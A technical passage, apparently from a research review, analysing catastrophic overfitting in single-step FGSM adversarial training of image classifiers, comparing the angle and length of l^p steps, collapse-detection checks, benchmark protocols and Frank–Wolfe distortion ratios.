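| 4 | 1/3 | 0.938 | 1.033 |

At p = 32 the error is negligible. At p = 4 the expansion returns a value above 1, which no cosine can have.

The entropy gap is also very sensitive to the smallest entries, because H_m weights every coordinate equally. Changing the last entry of g from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the gap from 1.00 to 2.20 but only lowers PR1 from 2.40 to 2.33. If an entry is exactly zero, the gap is infinite. An implementation must either leave out zero entries and lower d to match, or replace them with a small constant, whose value affects the gap.

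PR1 and the gap often move in opposite directions, as they would if both simply measured concentration, but they can also fall together. For example, the gradient (6, 1, 1, 1) has a PR1 of 2.08 and a gap of 0.75, both lower than for (4, 2, 1, 0.1). This matters for reading Mehouachi and Jabari's training curves, where PR1 and the entropy gap drop together when the network collapses.

### Two idealised gradients

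For an image with thousands of coordinates, we can estimate the angle by assuming that the gradient's entries are independent draws from one distribution. Averages over coordinates then approach expected values, and the FGSM cosine approaches the mean absolute value of an entry divided by its root mean square.

For Gaussian entries, this ratio is √(2/π) = 0.798, which corresponds to an angle of 37.1°, and the entropy gap is ln 2, about 0.69. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, so more entries are tiny and a few are very large. It gives a cosine of 1/√2 = 0.707, an angle of 45°, and an entropy gap of 1. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 coordinates, PR1 is about 1,956 for the Gaussian gradient and 1,536 for the Laplace gradient. The original participation ratios are 1,024 and 512, respectively.

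Even a gradient with no special structure makes a large angle with its own sign vector, so an angle of 40° does not by itself indicate a problem.

Evaluating the exact formula under the same assumptions shows how angle and length change with the order:

| Order p | Angle, Gaussian | Angle, Laplace | l2 length relative to FGSM, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 37.1° | 45.0° | 1 |
| 32 | 35.4° | 43.2° | 0.77 |
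| 8 | 30.1° | 37.2° | 0.35 |
| 4 | 21.9° | 27.6° | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0.018 |

The lengths assume d = 3,072 and the same ε in every row. For Laplace entries they differ by less than 0.01.

Going from FGSM to p = 32 turns the step by less than two degrees but shortens it by nearly a quarter. At p = 8, the angle between the step and the gradient is seven or eight degrees smaller than with FGSM, and the step has lost about two thirds of its length. For gradients like these, lowering p changes the step's length much sooner than its direction. If a slightly lower p were enough to prevent a collapse, the shorter step would be a more obvious explanation than the change in direction.

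### The same ratio in earlier work

The ratio of the l1 norm to the l2 norm was a measure of sparsity long before anyone applied it to adversarial training. In 2004 Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, used it to control how many components a decomposition of images relies on. Hoyer's measure is

sparseness = (√d − ‖x‖_1/‖x‖_2) / (√d − 1)

The Hoyer sparsity of a gradient g with d entries, (√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1), is 1 when only one entry is nonzero and 0 when all entries have the same magnitude. Dividing the numerator and denominator by √d gives (1 − cos) / (1 − 1/√d), where cos is the cosine of the angle between the FGSM step and the gradient. In high dimension, the sparsity is therefore nearly one minus that cosine. It is about 0.21 for the Gaussian gradient and 0.30 for the Laplace gradient.

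According to *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hoyer's measure meets all but one of the criteria that a well-known survey set for sparsity measures. It fails the requirement that joining copies of a vector end to end should leave its sparsity unchanged. The 1 in Hoyer's denominator causes this failure, but the FGSM cosine meets the requirement. *DeepHoyer* (2019) turned the ratio into a penalty for training sparser neural networks, partly because rescaling a vector does not change it.

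*signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues, 2018) is a closer precedent, from optimization. It studies a training method that updates each weight using only the sign of its gradient, much as FGSM does with pixels. It defines the density of a vector as ‖v‖_1² / (d‖v‖_2²), which is PR1/d, the squared cosine. In an experiment with a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the gradient with respect to the weights, computed over the full dataset at every epoch, stayed dense throughout training. This result doesn't carry over to the gradient of a single image with respect to its pixels, because it concerns weight gradients averaged over many images.

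Their theory, which is more relevant here, compares the density of the gradient with that of the curvature, meaning how widely each is spread over the coordinates. Sign steps do badly when the gradient is sparse and the curvature is dense, because they then move many coordinates that have small gradients but strong curvature. Mehouachi and Jabari explain the collapse in a similar way, as the result of combining concentrated gradients with a step that moves every pixel. But their measures, PR1 and the entropy gap, don't include curvature, so two networks can have the same PR1 even when FGSM is an excellent attack on one and useless on the other.

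### Angles on real networks

*Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured the cosine between the input gradient and its sign for 1,000 ImageNet-type images, using an ensemble of three classifiers. The average was 0.64, an angle of about 50°, which corresponds to a PR1 of roughly 41% of the dimension. These gradients are therefore more concentrated than the Laplace gradient.

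One possible reason is that gradient sizes vary across an image, for example between an object and its background. If the gradient's entries were Gaussian but seven times as large in one half of the image as in the other, the cosine would fall from 0.798 to 0.64.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the sign step's equal pixel changes with 64 levels. They sorted the pixels by gradient size and gave the group with the smallest gradients a weight of 1/64 and the group with the largest a weight just below 2. The average cosine rose to 0.84, an angle of about 33°. They did not aim for 1 because their adversarial examples had to fool other networks, whose gradients point in somewhat different directions.

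Their three classifiers were trained without adversarial examples, and the gradients came from an attack that aims for a chosen wrong class. Adversarial training changes the input gradient considerably, so 0.64 is at best a rough guide to the angle during single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

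## Detecting a collapse and testing the trained model

Detecting a collapse requires an attack stronger than the one used in training. Collapse can also occur with single-step attacks other than FGSM, as it did with a one-step version of DeepFool in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021).

The timing of the collapse varies a lot. Plain FGSM training collapsed around epoch 13 in that study and at epochs 19 to 21 in three runs by Pan. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), it collapsed around epoch 30 without a random start and around epoch 180 with one. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), training with a random start collapsed after about epoch 70. A trial run of 30 epochs would have missed both random-start collapses.

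### Alignment before and after the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw gradient alignment drop from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch when their ResNet-18 collapsed. Gradient alignment was highly correlated with the attack cosine in all their experiments.

Their four-filter network collapsed in the same way around epoch 6, and it was small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, roughly its value before the collapse. They could not find such a filter in the deep network.

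The sign of a collapse is a sudden drop in alignment, not a slow decline. A slow decline also occurs in training on ten-step PGD, and it occurred in the FGSM runs on ImageNet that did not collapse.

With one reading per epoch, the attack cosine and robustness seem to fall at the same time. Even checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) 100 batches apart didn't show which fell first. Between Pan's last healthy checkpoint and the next, the cosine fell from 0.82 to 0.00 along with robustness. Only readings every 50 batches showed the cosine falling first, from 0.79 to 0.32 in the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. At about 383 batches per epoch, this gives a warning of half to three quarters of an epoch. Pan saw this in three runs that differed only in their random numbers, but all of them used the same network and training method.

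Two of these runs also showed an earlier sign. In the last 3,000 batches before the collapse, the variance of the cosine grew by a factor of 150 to 280, and successive readings became more strongly correlated. Many systems behave like this near a tipping point. Some of the extra variance may come from the decline itself, though, because any window that includes a steep fall has a high variance. Pan looked for similar signs in published curves with one reading per epoch and found them before only 3 of 11 collapses.

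### Gradient concentration during the collapse

Mehouachi and Jabari tracked the participation ratios PR and PR1 and the entropy gap on CIFAR-10 test images during FGSM training. All three dropped sharply when the network collapsed, which Mehouachi and Jabari take as evidence that concentrated gradients trigger the collapse.

The fall in the entropy gap does not fit this account well, because a more concentrated gradient usually has a larger gap. Two simple families of gradients make this precise. If the magnitudes |g_i| follow a gamma distribution, which includes the Laplace gradient as a special case, then in high dimension

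PR1/d = 1 / (1 + ΔH)

If the logarithms of the magnitudes follow a normal distribution instead, the relation is

PR1/d = e^(−ΔH)

In both families, PR1 can only fall if the gap rises. PR1 and the gap can fall together only if the gradient changes shape, for example if a few entries become very large and fewer of the others stay close to zero. Suppose 3 of the 3,072 entries are fifty times as large as the rest, which are all equal. PR1 is then about 980 and the gap about 0.18, compared with 1,956 and 0.69 for the Gaussian gradient. Histograms of the magnitudes before and after a collapse would show whether this kind of change occurs.

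The gap's sensitivity to zero entries could also contribute. Mehouachi and Jabari saw the gradient's norm grow as the collapse began, so fewer entries would round to zero.

Their supplement describes a longer sequence, in which both PR1 and the gap rise moderately, drop, and then partly recover in what they call a compensatory response. They consider this analysis preliminary, although the pattern recurred in several runs. The rise could serve as a warning if it reliably came before the collapse, but they don't report how many batches ahead it comes or how often it occurs in healthy runs. The drop coincides with the collapse, so it could be a cause or a consequence. For now, both measures are best treated as signs that accompany a collapse. Logging them and the attack cosine every 50 batches could show which changes first.

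### Readings that mislead

Clean accuracy is the worst guide for detecting a collapse, since it often improves during one. The training loss is hardly better. When Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a robust network to a collapsed one, the training loss changed by at most 7.5% while most of the robustness disappeared.

Accuracy on the training attack is more useful, and training already computes it. A sudden jump is a reason to run a stronger attack immediately, but it doesn't prove a collapse, since accuracy can also jump after a cut in the learning rate.

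A weak iterative attack can be as misleading as FGSM. After the collapse, Pan tested the network with three PGD steps of 2/255 each and measured a robust accuracy of 86%, but ten-step PGD broke it. Three such steps can move a pixel by at most 6/255, less than the training radius of 8/255. Pan attributes the high score mainly to gradient masking, where the loss around an image becomes so flat or irregular that a short attack fails to find nearby adversarial examples.

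A difference between FGSM and PGD accuracy does not necessarily indicate a collapse, since Pan found differences of 15 percentage points in healthy runs. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* instead measures the distance between the network's raw outputs on the FGSM example and the PGD example. This distance grew rapidly at both collapses, at the same time as the loss under PGD.

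Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained in half precision but always tested in single precision, because rounding errors in the gradients can weaken the attack and make a network look more robust than it is.

To compare training norms, all networks must be tested with the same attack. Mehouachi and Jabari trained networks with several orders p and found that accuracy under an l2 attack stayed stable for all of them, including high orders that collapsed under l-infinity PGD-50, so testing with the l2 attack alone would have missed the collapse.

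### How often to check, and when to worry

A reasonable minimum check is to run PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch. With 49,000 training images, this adds about 10,000 gradient computations to the 98,000 that a single-step epoch needs, or roughly 10%. Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a training minibatch instead, which also works because a collapsed network fails on its training images too. Logging accuracy on both training and held-out images can distinguish a collapse from an ordinary generalization gap. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, a network trained with GradAlign reached 58.46% accuracy under PGD-10 on training images and 48.17% on test images, which is a generalization gap without a collapse.

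Checking once per epoch is enough to find a collapse but usually too infrequent to predict one. For about the same computation, we can test one batch of 128 held-out images every 50 batches. The accuracy estimate is noisier, with a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points instead of 1.6, but we can also compare the PGD perturbations with the FGSM step on the same images. This gives the attack cosine at the time resolution at which Pan saw it decline. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) checks more often, on a random validation batch every 20 batches, and switches briefly to PGD training when robust accuracy drops.

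How large a drop should raise an alarm depends on how much a healthy run fluctuates. Over 600 epochs of healthy CIFAR-10 training, Pan never saw validation accuracy under PGD-10 fall more than 6.5 points below its previous best. In the first abnormal epoch of every collapse, accuracy was at least 9.6 points below its previous best. Pan therefore set the alarm at 8 points. On one seed, an alarm at 10 points went off one epoch later, when Pan's remedy no longer worked, and the run ended at 7.94% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of 50.61%. An alarm at 3 points went off repeatedly in healthy runs.

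To label collapses in finished runs, Pan uses three conditions on the validation curves:

- accuracy under PGD-10 drops by more than 30 points in one epoch;
- it stays below 10% for the next three epochs;
- accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

These thresholds suit CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the best fast methods reach only about 32% accuracy under PGD-10, so a drop of 30 points is barely possible. A threshold relative to the best value so far would transfer more easily to other datasets.

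The checks can also affect the run. Pan found that adding measurements between batches changed which seeds collapsed, because the measurements took random numbers that training would otherwise have used. Giving the checks their own random generator should avoid this. Without one, results for two norms could differ just because the runs were logged differently.

Stopping training when a collapse is detected saves a network that is only partly robust. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments at 16/255, random-start FGSM with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training. Clean accuracy is often lower too, because the saved network has had only part of its training.

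### The FastAT Benchmark

Published results are hard to compare because they differ in network, training length and data. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase and trained them all in the same way. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation.
2. Train a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs in batches of 128, without extra data. The learning rate follows a fixed one-cycle schedule, and every method uses label smoothing and a running average of the weights.
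3. After each epoch, measure accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images. Keep the checkpoint with the highest value.
4. Test this checkpoint with PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50, AutoAttack and a further strong attack called CR.
5. Repeat with three seeds and report the mean and standard deviation, along with training time and peak memory.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients and so can succeed where gradient masking stops PGD. Accuracy is normally lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. For 18 of the 21 methods in the CIFAR-10 results, it was 3.7 to 6.3 points lower than under PGD-50. A much larger difference suggests gradient masking, as in two of the methods below.

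| Method | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM (FGSM with stronger noise) | 78.59% | 53.64% | 53.07% | 47.77 ± 0.41% |
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 42.99% | 42.49% | 37.28 ± 0.30% |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 52.40% | 51.46% | 38.33 ± 1.55% |
| ELLE (a penalty for local non-linearity) | 77.78% | 50.74% | 47.19% | 32.46 ± 25.27% |

SSAT and ELLE score nearly as high as N-FGSM under PGD-10, but SSAT is more than nine points behind under AutoAttack. ELLE's standard deviation of 25.27 points under AutoAttack suggests that one run failed. The means and standard deviations fit two similar runs and a third that scored about 47% under PGD-10, 37% under PGD-50 and 3% under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD-10 alone would have missed the failure.

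The usual difference between PGD and AutoAttack scores depends on the network, so it should be estimated from other methods in the same set-up. In Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments with a larger network, their adaptive method scored 51.31% under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack, a difference of almost nine points. N-FGSM's scores differed by almost eight points on the same network, so the larger difference is mostly due to the set-up.

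### What the best checkpoint hides

Choosing the best checkpoint is a poor way to test whether a training method is stable, because a run can collapse after its best epoch and still get a respectable score. It does make sense for someone who wants a usable network.

When Pan retrained plain FGSM under the benchmark's protocol, all three runs collapsed by epoch 21 of 100. Yet plain FGSM scores 37.28% on the benchmark, with a standard deviation of only 0.30 points. The score comes from checkpoints that had not yet collapsed, partly because the running average of the weights loses its robustness later than the weights themselves. The small standard deviation shows only that the saved checkpoints were about equally robust.

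Mehouachi and Jabari ran into the same problem when they tested their own method under this protocol. On CIFAR-100, training with the adaptive norm alone collapsed late, after the epoch of the selected checkpoint, so the score of 24.27% under AutoAttack does not reflect the collapse. They disclose the collapse in a note to the results. On CIFAR-10, they also trained a control that combined the FGSM step with a noisy start and an extra loss term. One of its three runs dropped from 47% to 16% on the validation images at epoch 37. That run's checkpoint from epoch 33 still scored 39.21% under AutoAttack, while the other two runs averaged 49.34%.

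A comparison of norms should therefore report the whole validation curve for every seed and test results for both the final and the best network. Testing averaged weights also requires recomputing the statistics of the batch-normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. Pan's averaged networks scored no better than chance when tested with outdated statistics.

A failure may not show up even in the validation curve. Pan describes a selected checkpoint with 43.2% validation accuracy under PGD-10 but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. Its attack cosine was 0.055, so logging the cosine would have revealed the problem. In another run, validation accuracy and the cosine both looked healthy to the end, at 59.2% and 0.854, but accuracy on the test images was 25.6% under PGD-50. Pan thinks the network had memorized the validation distribution. However, the test used a longer attack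 as well as different images, so gradient masking could explain part of the difference. Running PGD-50 and AutoAttack on the validation images would distinguish between the two explanations.

### How many images and seeds

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured robust accuracy on 1,000 random test images, a common way to save time. At an accuracy near 50%, this gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. Using the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images reduces it to 0.5 points, which matters when two norms differ by only a point or two.

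The number of seeds is a more serious limit. If a method collapses with probability r in each run, the chance of seeing no collapse in n independent runs is (1 − r)^n. Pan had no collapses in four seeds and calculated that, at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 53%. For the three seeds of the benchmark, the same calculation gives 63%. Ruling out a collapse rate of 10% or more would take 29 runs without a collapse.

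## Training with one fixed norm, and separating direction from length

The simplest way to use the l^p step is to choose one order p before training and keep it for every image. Mehouachi and Jabari tried this with a range of orders on three datasets. Lower orders made training more stable and the networks less robust. The experiments don't show whether training was more stable because the step followed the gradient more closely or because it was shorter.

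### Results at fixed orders

All runs lasted 30 epochs and used a radius of 8/255 and the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Mehouachi and Jabari trained a WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network than the ResNet-18 used in most of the studies described so far. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they trained a PreAct ResNet-18.

At p = 2 and p = 4, training did not collapse, but robust accuracy under PGD-50 was only 20% to 40%. At p = 32 and above, robust accuracy was higher at first, but training then collapsed. The highest stable p was somewhere between 16 and 32 on CIFAR-10, below 16 on CIFAR-100, and higher on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. No single p was both stable and robust on all three datasets, so Mehouachi and Jabari went on to choose p separately for each image.

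"Stable" here means stable for 30 epochs. Their figures present low orders as preventing the collapse, but their more cautious conclusion is that lowering p everywhere can delay it without ruling it out. Some of the random-start FGSM runs described earlier collapsed only after 70 or 90 epochs, so a 30-epoch run can't show whether a low p prevents the collapse or only delays it.

The low robust accuracy at low orders is easier to explain. If the entries of the gradient are roughly Gaussian, the p = 2 step changes the most affected pixel value by about 0.5/255, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. At p = 4 the largest change is about 1.7/255. PGD-50 can change every pixel value by 8/255, so the test attack is far stronger than any attack used in training.

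### The length of the step at each order

For orders of 2 and above, a perturbation with l^p norm ε satisfies

‖δ‖_2 ≤ ε · d^(1/2 − 1/p)

The two sides are equal when all entries have the same magnitude. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, this gives the following limits. The last column gives the FGSM step of the same l2 length.

| Order p | Largest l2 length, in units of ε | Equivalent FGSM step for ε = 8/255 |
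|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.14/255 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 1.1/255 |
| 8 | 20.3 | 2.9/255 |
| 16 | 33.6 | 4.8/255 |
| 32 | 43.1 | 6.2/255 |
| ∞ | 55.4 | 8/255 |

With Gaussian gradients, the actual lengths are at most about 6% below these limits.

The formula comes from Mehouachi and Jabari, who point out that l-infinity steps can land very far from the original image when d is large. They interpret lowering p as reducing the dimension. Setting d^(1/2 − 1/p) equal to √d_e gives an effective dimension d_e of about 1,126 at p = 16 and 55 at p = 4. They then use the participation ratio to measure the gradient's own effective dimension, which leads them to the angle. Their argument for lowering p therefore starts from length, although they explain the collapse in terms of direction.

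A norm order p chosen on small images shortens the step more on large ones. With p = 32, the largest possible step length is 0.78 times that of FGSM on CIFAR-10 but 0.69 times on ImageNet, whose images have about 150,000 coordinates.

The stable l2 run at the start of their paper used steps only as long as an FGSM step of 0.6/255. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 worked up to 6/255, so steps this short should be stable in either norm.

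### Evidence that length matters

Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who credit the random start with shortening the perturbation, calculated its length as follows. In each coordinate, the starting value is uniform between −ε and ε. The attack adds α in the direction of the gradient's sign and clips the result. With probability α/(2ε) the coordinate ends up clipped at ε, and otherwise it lands uniformly between α − ε and ε. Averaging the squares over all coordinates gives

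expected ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

The calculation treats the sign as independent of the starting value. In high dimension the bound is nearly exact.

For ε = 8/255, random-start perturbations with α = 8/255, 10/255 and 16/255 are as long as plain FGSM steps of 6.5/255, 7.1/255 and 8/255. Wong and colleagues tried all three, and only the run with α = 16/255 collapsed.

A more direct test is the early-stopped comparison mentioned earlier, in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion matched the random start with a shorter FGSM step. The full-length step did much worse (averages over five networks, under PGD-50-10 at 8/255):

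| Training attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8/255 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| FGSM, step 7/255 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| FGSM with random start, α = 10/255 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

Multiplying the FGSM step by 7/8 leaves its direction unchanged, so the gain of nine percentage points comes from shortening the step. Because training used early stopping, the figures show how robust the networks became before any collapse, but not whether they would have stayed robust. Without early stopping, plain FGSM became unreliable just above 6/255.

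This limit is close to the one for fixed orders. On CIFAR-10, training became unstable somewhere between p = 16 and p = 32. At 8/255, a p = 16 step is at most as long as an FGSM step of 4.8/255, and a p = 32 step is at most as long as one of 6.2/255. Step length would roughly account for the instability even if turning the step towards the gradient had no effect. The turn is also small, less than two degrees at p = 32 for Gaussian gradients.

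The agreement could be a coincidence, because the FGSM limit comes from a smaller network trained with a different optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Random-start results on the WideResNet provide a partial check. In Mehouachi and Jabari's comparison tables, random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 reached 57.24% accuracy under PGD-50-10 at a radius of 6/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. Depending on the step size, these perturbations are about as long as FGSM steps of 5/255 and 7/255. The upper limit is approximate, because a separate set of random-start networks at 8/255 scored 35.77% under AutoAttack, so at least some of them did not collapse.

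CIFAR-100 fits the same pattern. Random-start training at 6/255 still worked, but robust accuracy varied by 2.79 points between seeds, compared with 0.19 on CIFAR-10, so the runs may already have been close to collapse. The random-start steps were about as long as those at p = 16, where fixed-norm training on CIFAR-100 began to fail.

Collapsed networks resist the full FGSM step but not a shorter one. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, their accuracy was lowest when the step was about 20% of its full length. The shorter step makes the same angle with the gradient as the full one, so the training attack pointed in a harmful direction but was too long.

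Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured how a perturbation's length affects the error of the linear approximation that FGSM relies on. They took FGSM perturbations of 8/255 for 512 test images and set various fractions of the coordinates to zero, which reduces the l2 length but leaves the largest entry at 8/255. The error depended strongly on the l2 length, both in a normally trained ResNet-18 and in one trained with PGD.

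Removing coordinates shortens the perturbation and widens its angle to the gradient, whereas lowering p narrows the angle. If a random quarter of the coordinates remains, the length and the cosine of the angle are both halved. For a Gaussian gradient, the angle widens from 37° to about 66°. The linear approximation nevertheless becomes more accurate. This is the closest that existing evidence comes to separating length from direction, although it concerns the approximation error in trained networks, not the stability of training.

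The length of a perturbation may partly be a proxy for the strength of the attack. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) reports random-start FGSM training on groups of CIFAR-10 images sorted by gradient norm. In every group, a larger step size made collapse more likely, and the groups with large gradients collapsed first. Rescaling a gradient does not change the FGSM step, so at a given step size the perturbations in all groups were about equally long. They differed in how much they raised the loss, which to first order is proportional to the gradient norm. Lowering p at a fixed ε reduces this rise in loss as well as the length of the perturbation.

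### Where length falls short

The SVHN results are hard to explain by length. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM performed about as well as the other methods only up to 4/255 on SVHN, compared with 6/255 on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy on SVHN at 8/255 was 0.04%. Images in both datasets have 3,072 coordinates, so if the l2 length of the step were all that mattered, SVHN should tolerate lower orders than CIFAR-10, up to about p = 12 at a radius of 8/255, but Mehouachi and Jabari found that it tolerates higher orders.

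Network size can't explain this contradiction, because both groups trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on SVHN. Unusually concentrated gradients can't explain it either, because they barely shorten the step at high orders. Even if half the gradient's entries were a hundred times smaller than the other half, a p = 32 step would still be as long as FGSM at 5.9/255. But the training procedures differed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 15 epochs and increased the radius gradually over the first five, whereas the fixed-norm runs lasted 30 epochs and used Adam. Running plain FGSM at several radii under the fixed-norm settings would show whether the limit on SVHN really is lower.

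The SVHN results don't clearly support the angle explanation either. They would if SVHN gradients were spread more evenly than CIFAR-10 gradients, because a high-order step would then stay closer to the gradient. But Mehouachi and Jabari published participation ratios, which measure this spread, only for CIFAR-10. They also used a different network for each dataset, which could itself have changed the tolerated order.

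The random start also helps more than the shorter perturbation explains. Plain FGSM worked at 6/255 and failed at 7/255. With the recommended step size, the random start shortens the perturbation to 89% of the FGSM length. If only length mattered, this should raise the limit to somewhere between 6.8/255 and 7.9/255. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM with a random start worked up to 9/255, where the perturbation is as long as a plain FGSM step of 8/255. The discrepancy is larger when length is measured from the random starting point, where the attack computes its gradient, because the step from there is as long as an FGSM step of 8.6/255.

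In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) used stronger noise and avoided the collapse with perturbations about one and a half times as long as FGSM's. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that this method also collapses at larger radii. Two other methods allow longer steps by changing how the network trains. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) keeps the loss close to linear, and *Subspace Adversarial Training* (2021) restricts the weights to a subspace.

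No single l2 length is too long for every dataset. An FGSM step of 4/255 on ImageNet is about 3.5 times as long as the 8/255 step that leads to collapse on CIFAR-10, because ImageNet images have many more coordinates. But plain FGSM training at 4/255 did not collapse on ImageNet. The results at 6/255 conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 20.6% robust accuracy for plain FGSM and 0.1% with the random start, while de Jorge and colleagues measured 0.08% for plain FGSM and 16.49% with the random start. Neither result is good evidence about length, because similar runs differed so much.

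The length explanation is more plausible if a step counts as too long when the gradient changes substantially before the step ends. The convergence condition for the l2 attack has this form, since its constant K is proportional to both the length of the step and the curvature of the loss relative to its slope. A method that keeps the curvature low can therefore use a longer step. The condition also implies that the l2 attack has no special protection against steps that are too long, even though its step always points exactly along the gradient. On the same network, increasing the radius from 32/255 to the FGSM length of 443/255 makes K at least 14 times as large.

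### The length of Frank–Wolfe attacks

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, found another connection between l2 length and collapse. They use the l2 length of a multi-step attack on the network to detect how much the gradient changes.

Frank–Wolfe is an alternative to PGD. At each iteration it computes the full FGSM perturbation at the current point and moves a fraction γ of the way towards it. At the first iteration γ is 1, so the attack begins with the ordinary FGSM step. The perturbation is always a weighted average of the FGSM perturbations computed so far, so it never leaves the l-infinity cube.

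If a gradient entry keeps its sign throughout, the corresponding coordinate ends at +ε or −ε. If the sign changes, the contributions partly cancel and the coordinate ends up smaller. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measure this with the distortion ratio, which divides the l2 length of the perturbation by its maximum, ε√d. For a two-step attack in which k of the d signs change,

ratio = √(1 − 4(k/d) · γ(1 − γ))

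where γ is the fraction for the second step. With γ = 1/2, the changed coordinates cancel to zero and the ratio is √(1 − k/d). It is 0.95 if 10% of the signs change and 0.84 if 30% do. For longer attacks, they prove that the ratio depends on the angles between the sign vectors at each pair of iterations:

ratio = √(1 − 2 · Σ_{l<j} a_l · a_j · (1 − cos β_lj))

Here a_l is the weight of iteration l in the final average, and β_lj is the angle between the sign vectors at iterations l and j. If the ratio is near 1, the gradient's signs hardly changed, so the attack ended close to the original FGSM step. The length of a PGD perturbation doesn't show this, because PGD with large steps ends near a corner of the cube whether or not the signs change.

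On CIFAR-10, 20-step Frank–Wolfe attacks at 8/255 were almost as long as possible on robust networks and clearly shorter on normally trained ones. This held for three architectures. When a network collapsed during FGSM training, the ratio of the attack's length to the maximum possible length fell together with accuracy under PGD-10. The ratio stayed high during training on ten-step Frank–Wolfe attacks.

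Even a two-step attack was enough to detect the collapse, although it fooled the network only 16% of the time. More than 30% of the gradient signs changed between the two steps in collapsed networks, compared with as few as 10% in robust ones. Adding this ratio to the checks in the previous section requires only two gradients per image.

A short training step helps to avoid the collapse, even though the collapse is accompanied by a short Frank–Wolfe perturbation. These findings are compatible because the perturbation's length results from how the gradient behaves. If a single pixel dominates the gradient but no sign ever changes, the distortion ratio is 1 even though the FGSM step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The ratio therefore supports the view that FGSM fails when the gradient turns along the attack path, but it provides no evidence about the angle between the step and the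 gradient.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts used the ratio to decide how many attack steps to take during training. Their method measures it on the first few batches of each epoch. If the average is above a threshold, it halves the number of steps for the rest of the epoch, and otherwise it adds two. They fine-tuned normally trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at 8/255:

| Training attack | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Time |
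|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 40.64% | 35.97% | 11.1 minutes |
| Adaptive Frank–Wolfe, threshold 0.900 | 49.67% | 45.09% | 16.9 minutes |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.11% | 45.38% | 49.8 minutes |

The adaptive method came within half a point of ten-step PGD in about a third of the time. It kept the l-infinity norm and the full radius, and computed new gradients when the old ones were no longer accurate.

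### A length-matched experiment

Separating direction from length requires training runs in which one changes and the other stays fixed. Mehouachi and Jabari's fixed-norm runs don't include such a comparison. A brief search found none elsewhere, and no single-step l2 training at a radius large enough to be informative. The largest l2 radius in the runs described earlier, 128/255, has the same l2 length as an FGSM step of 2.3/255. The limit for plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, between 6/255 and 7/255, corresponds to l2 radii of about 330/255 to 390/255.

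The most direct design rescales each l^p step to the l2 length of the FGSM step, ε√d, and trains otherwise identical networks at several orders. For Gaussian gradients on CIFAR-10, the rescaled steps would look like this:

| Order p | Angle to the gradient | Enlargement | Largest entry after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 37.1° | 1 | 1.0ε |
| 32 | 35.4° | 1.3 | 1.1ε |
| 8 | 30.1° | 2.8 | 1.3ε |
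| 4 | 21.9° | 7.9 | 1.7ε |
| 2 | 0° | 55 | 3.6ε |

If the angle causes the collapse, networks trained at p = 4 or p = 2 should remain stable at radii where FGSM collapses. If the length causes it, these networks should collapse at about the same radius as FGSM. Comparing only p = 32 with FGSM would reveal little, because their angles are nearly the same.

The rescaled steps leave the l-infinity cube. Clipping them would undo the match by shortening them and turning them away from the gradient, so the experiment has to allow the larger entries. This is acceptable for studying what causes the collapse, but some perturbations might become large enough to change what an image shows.

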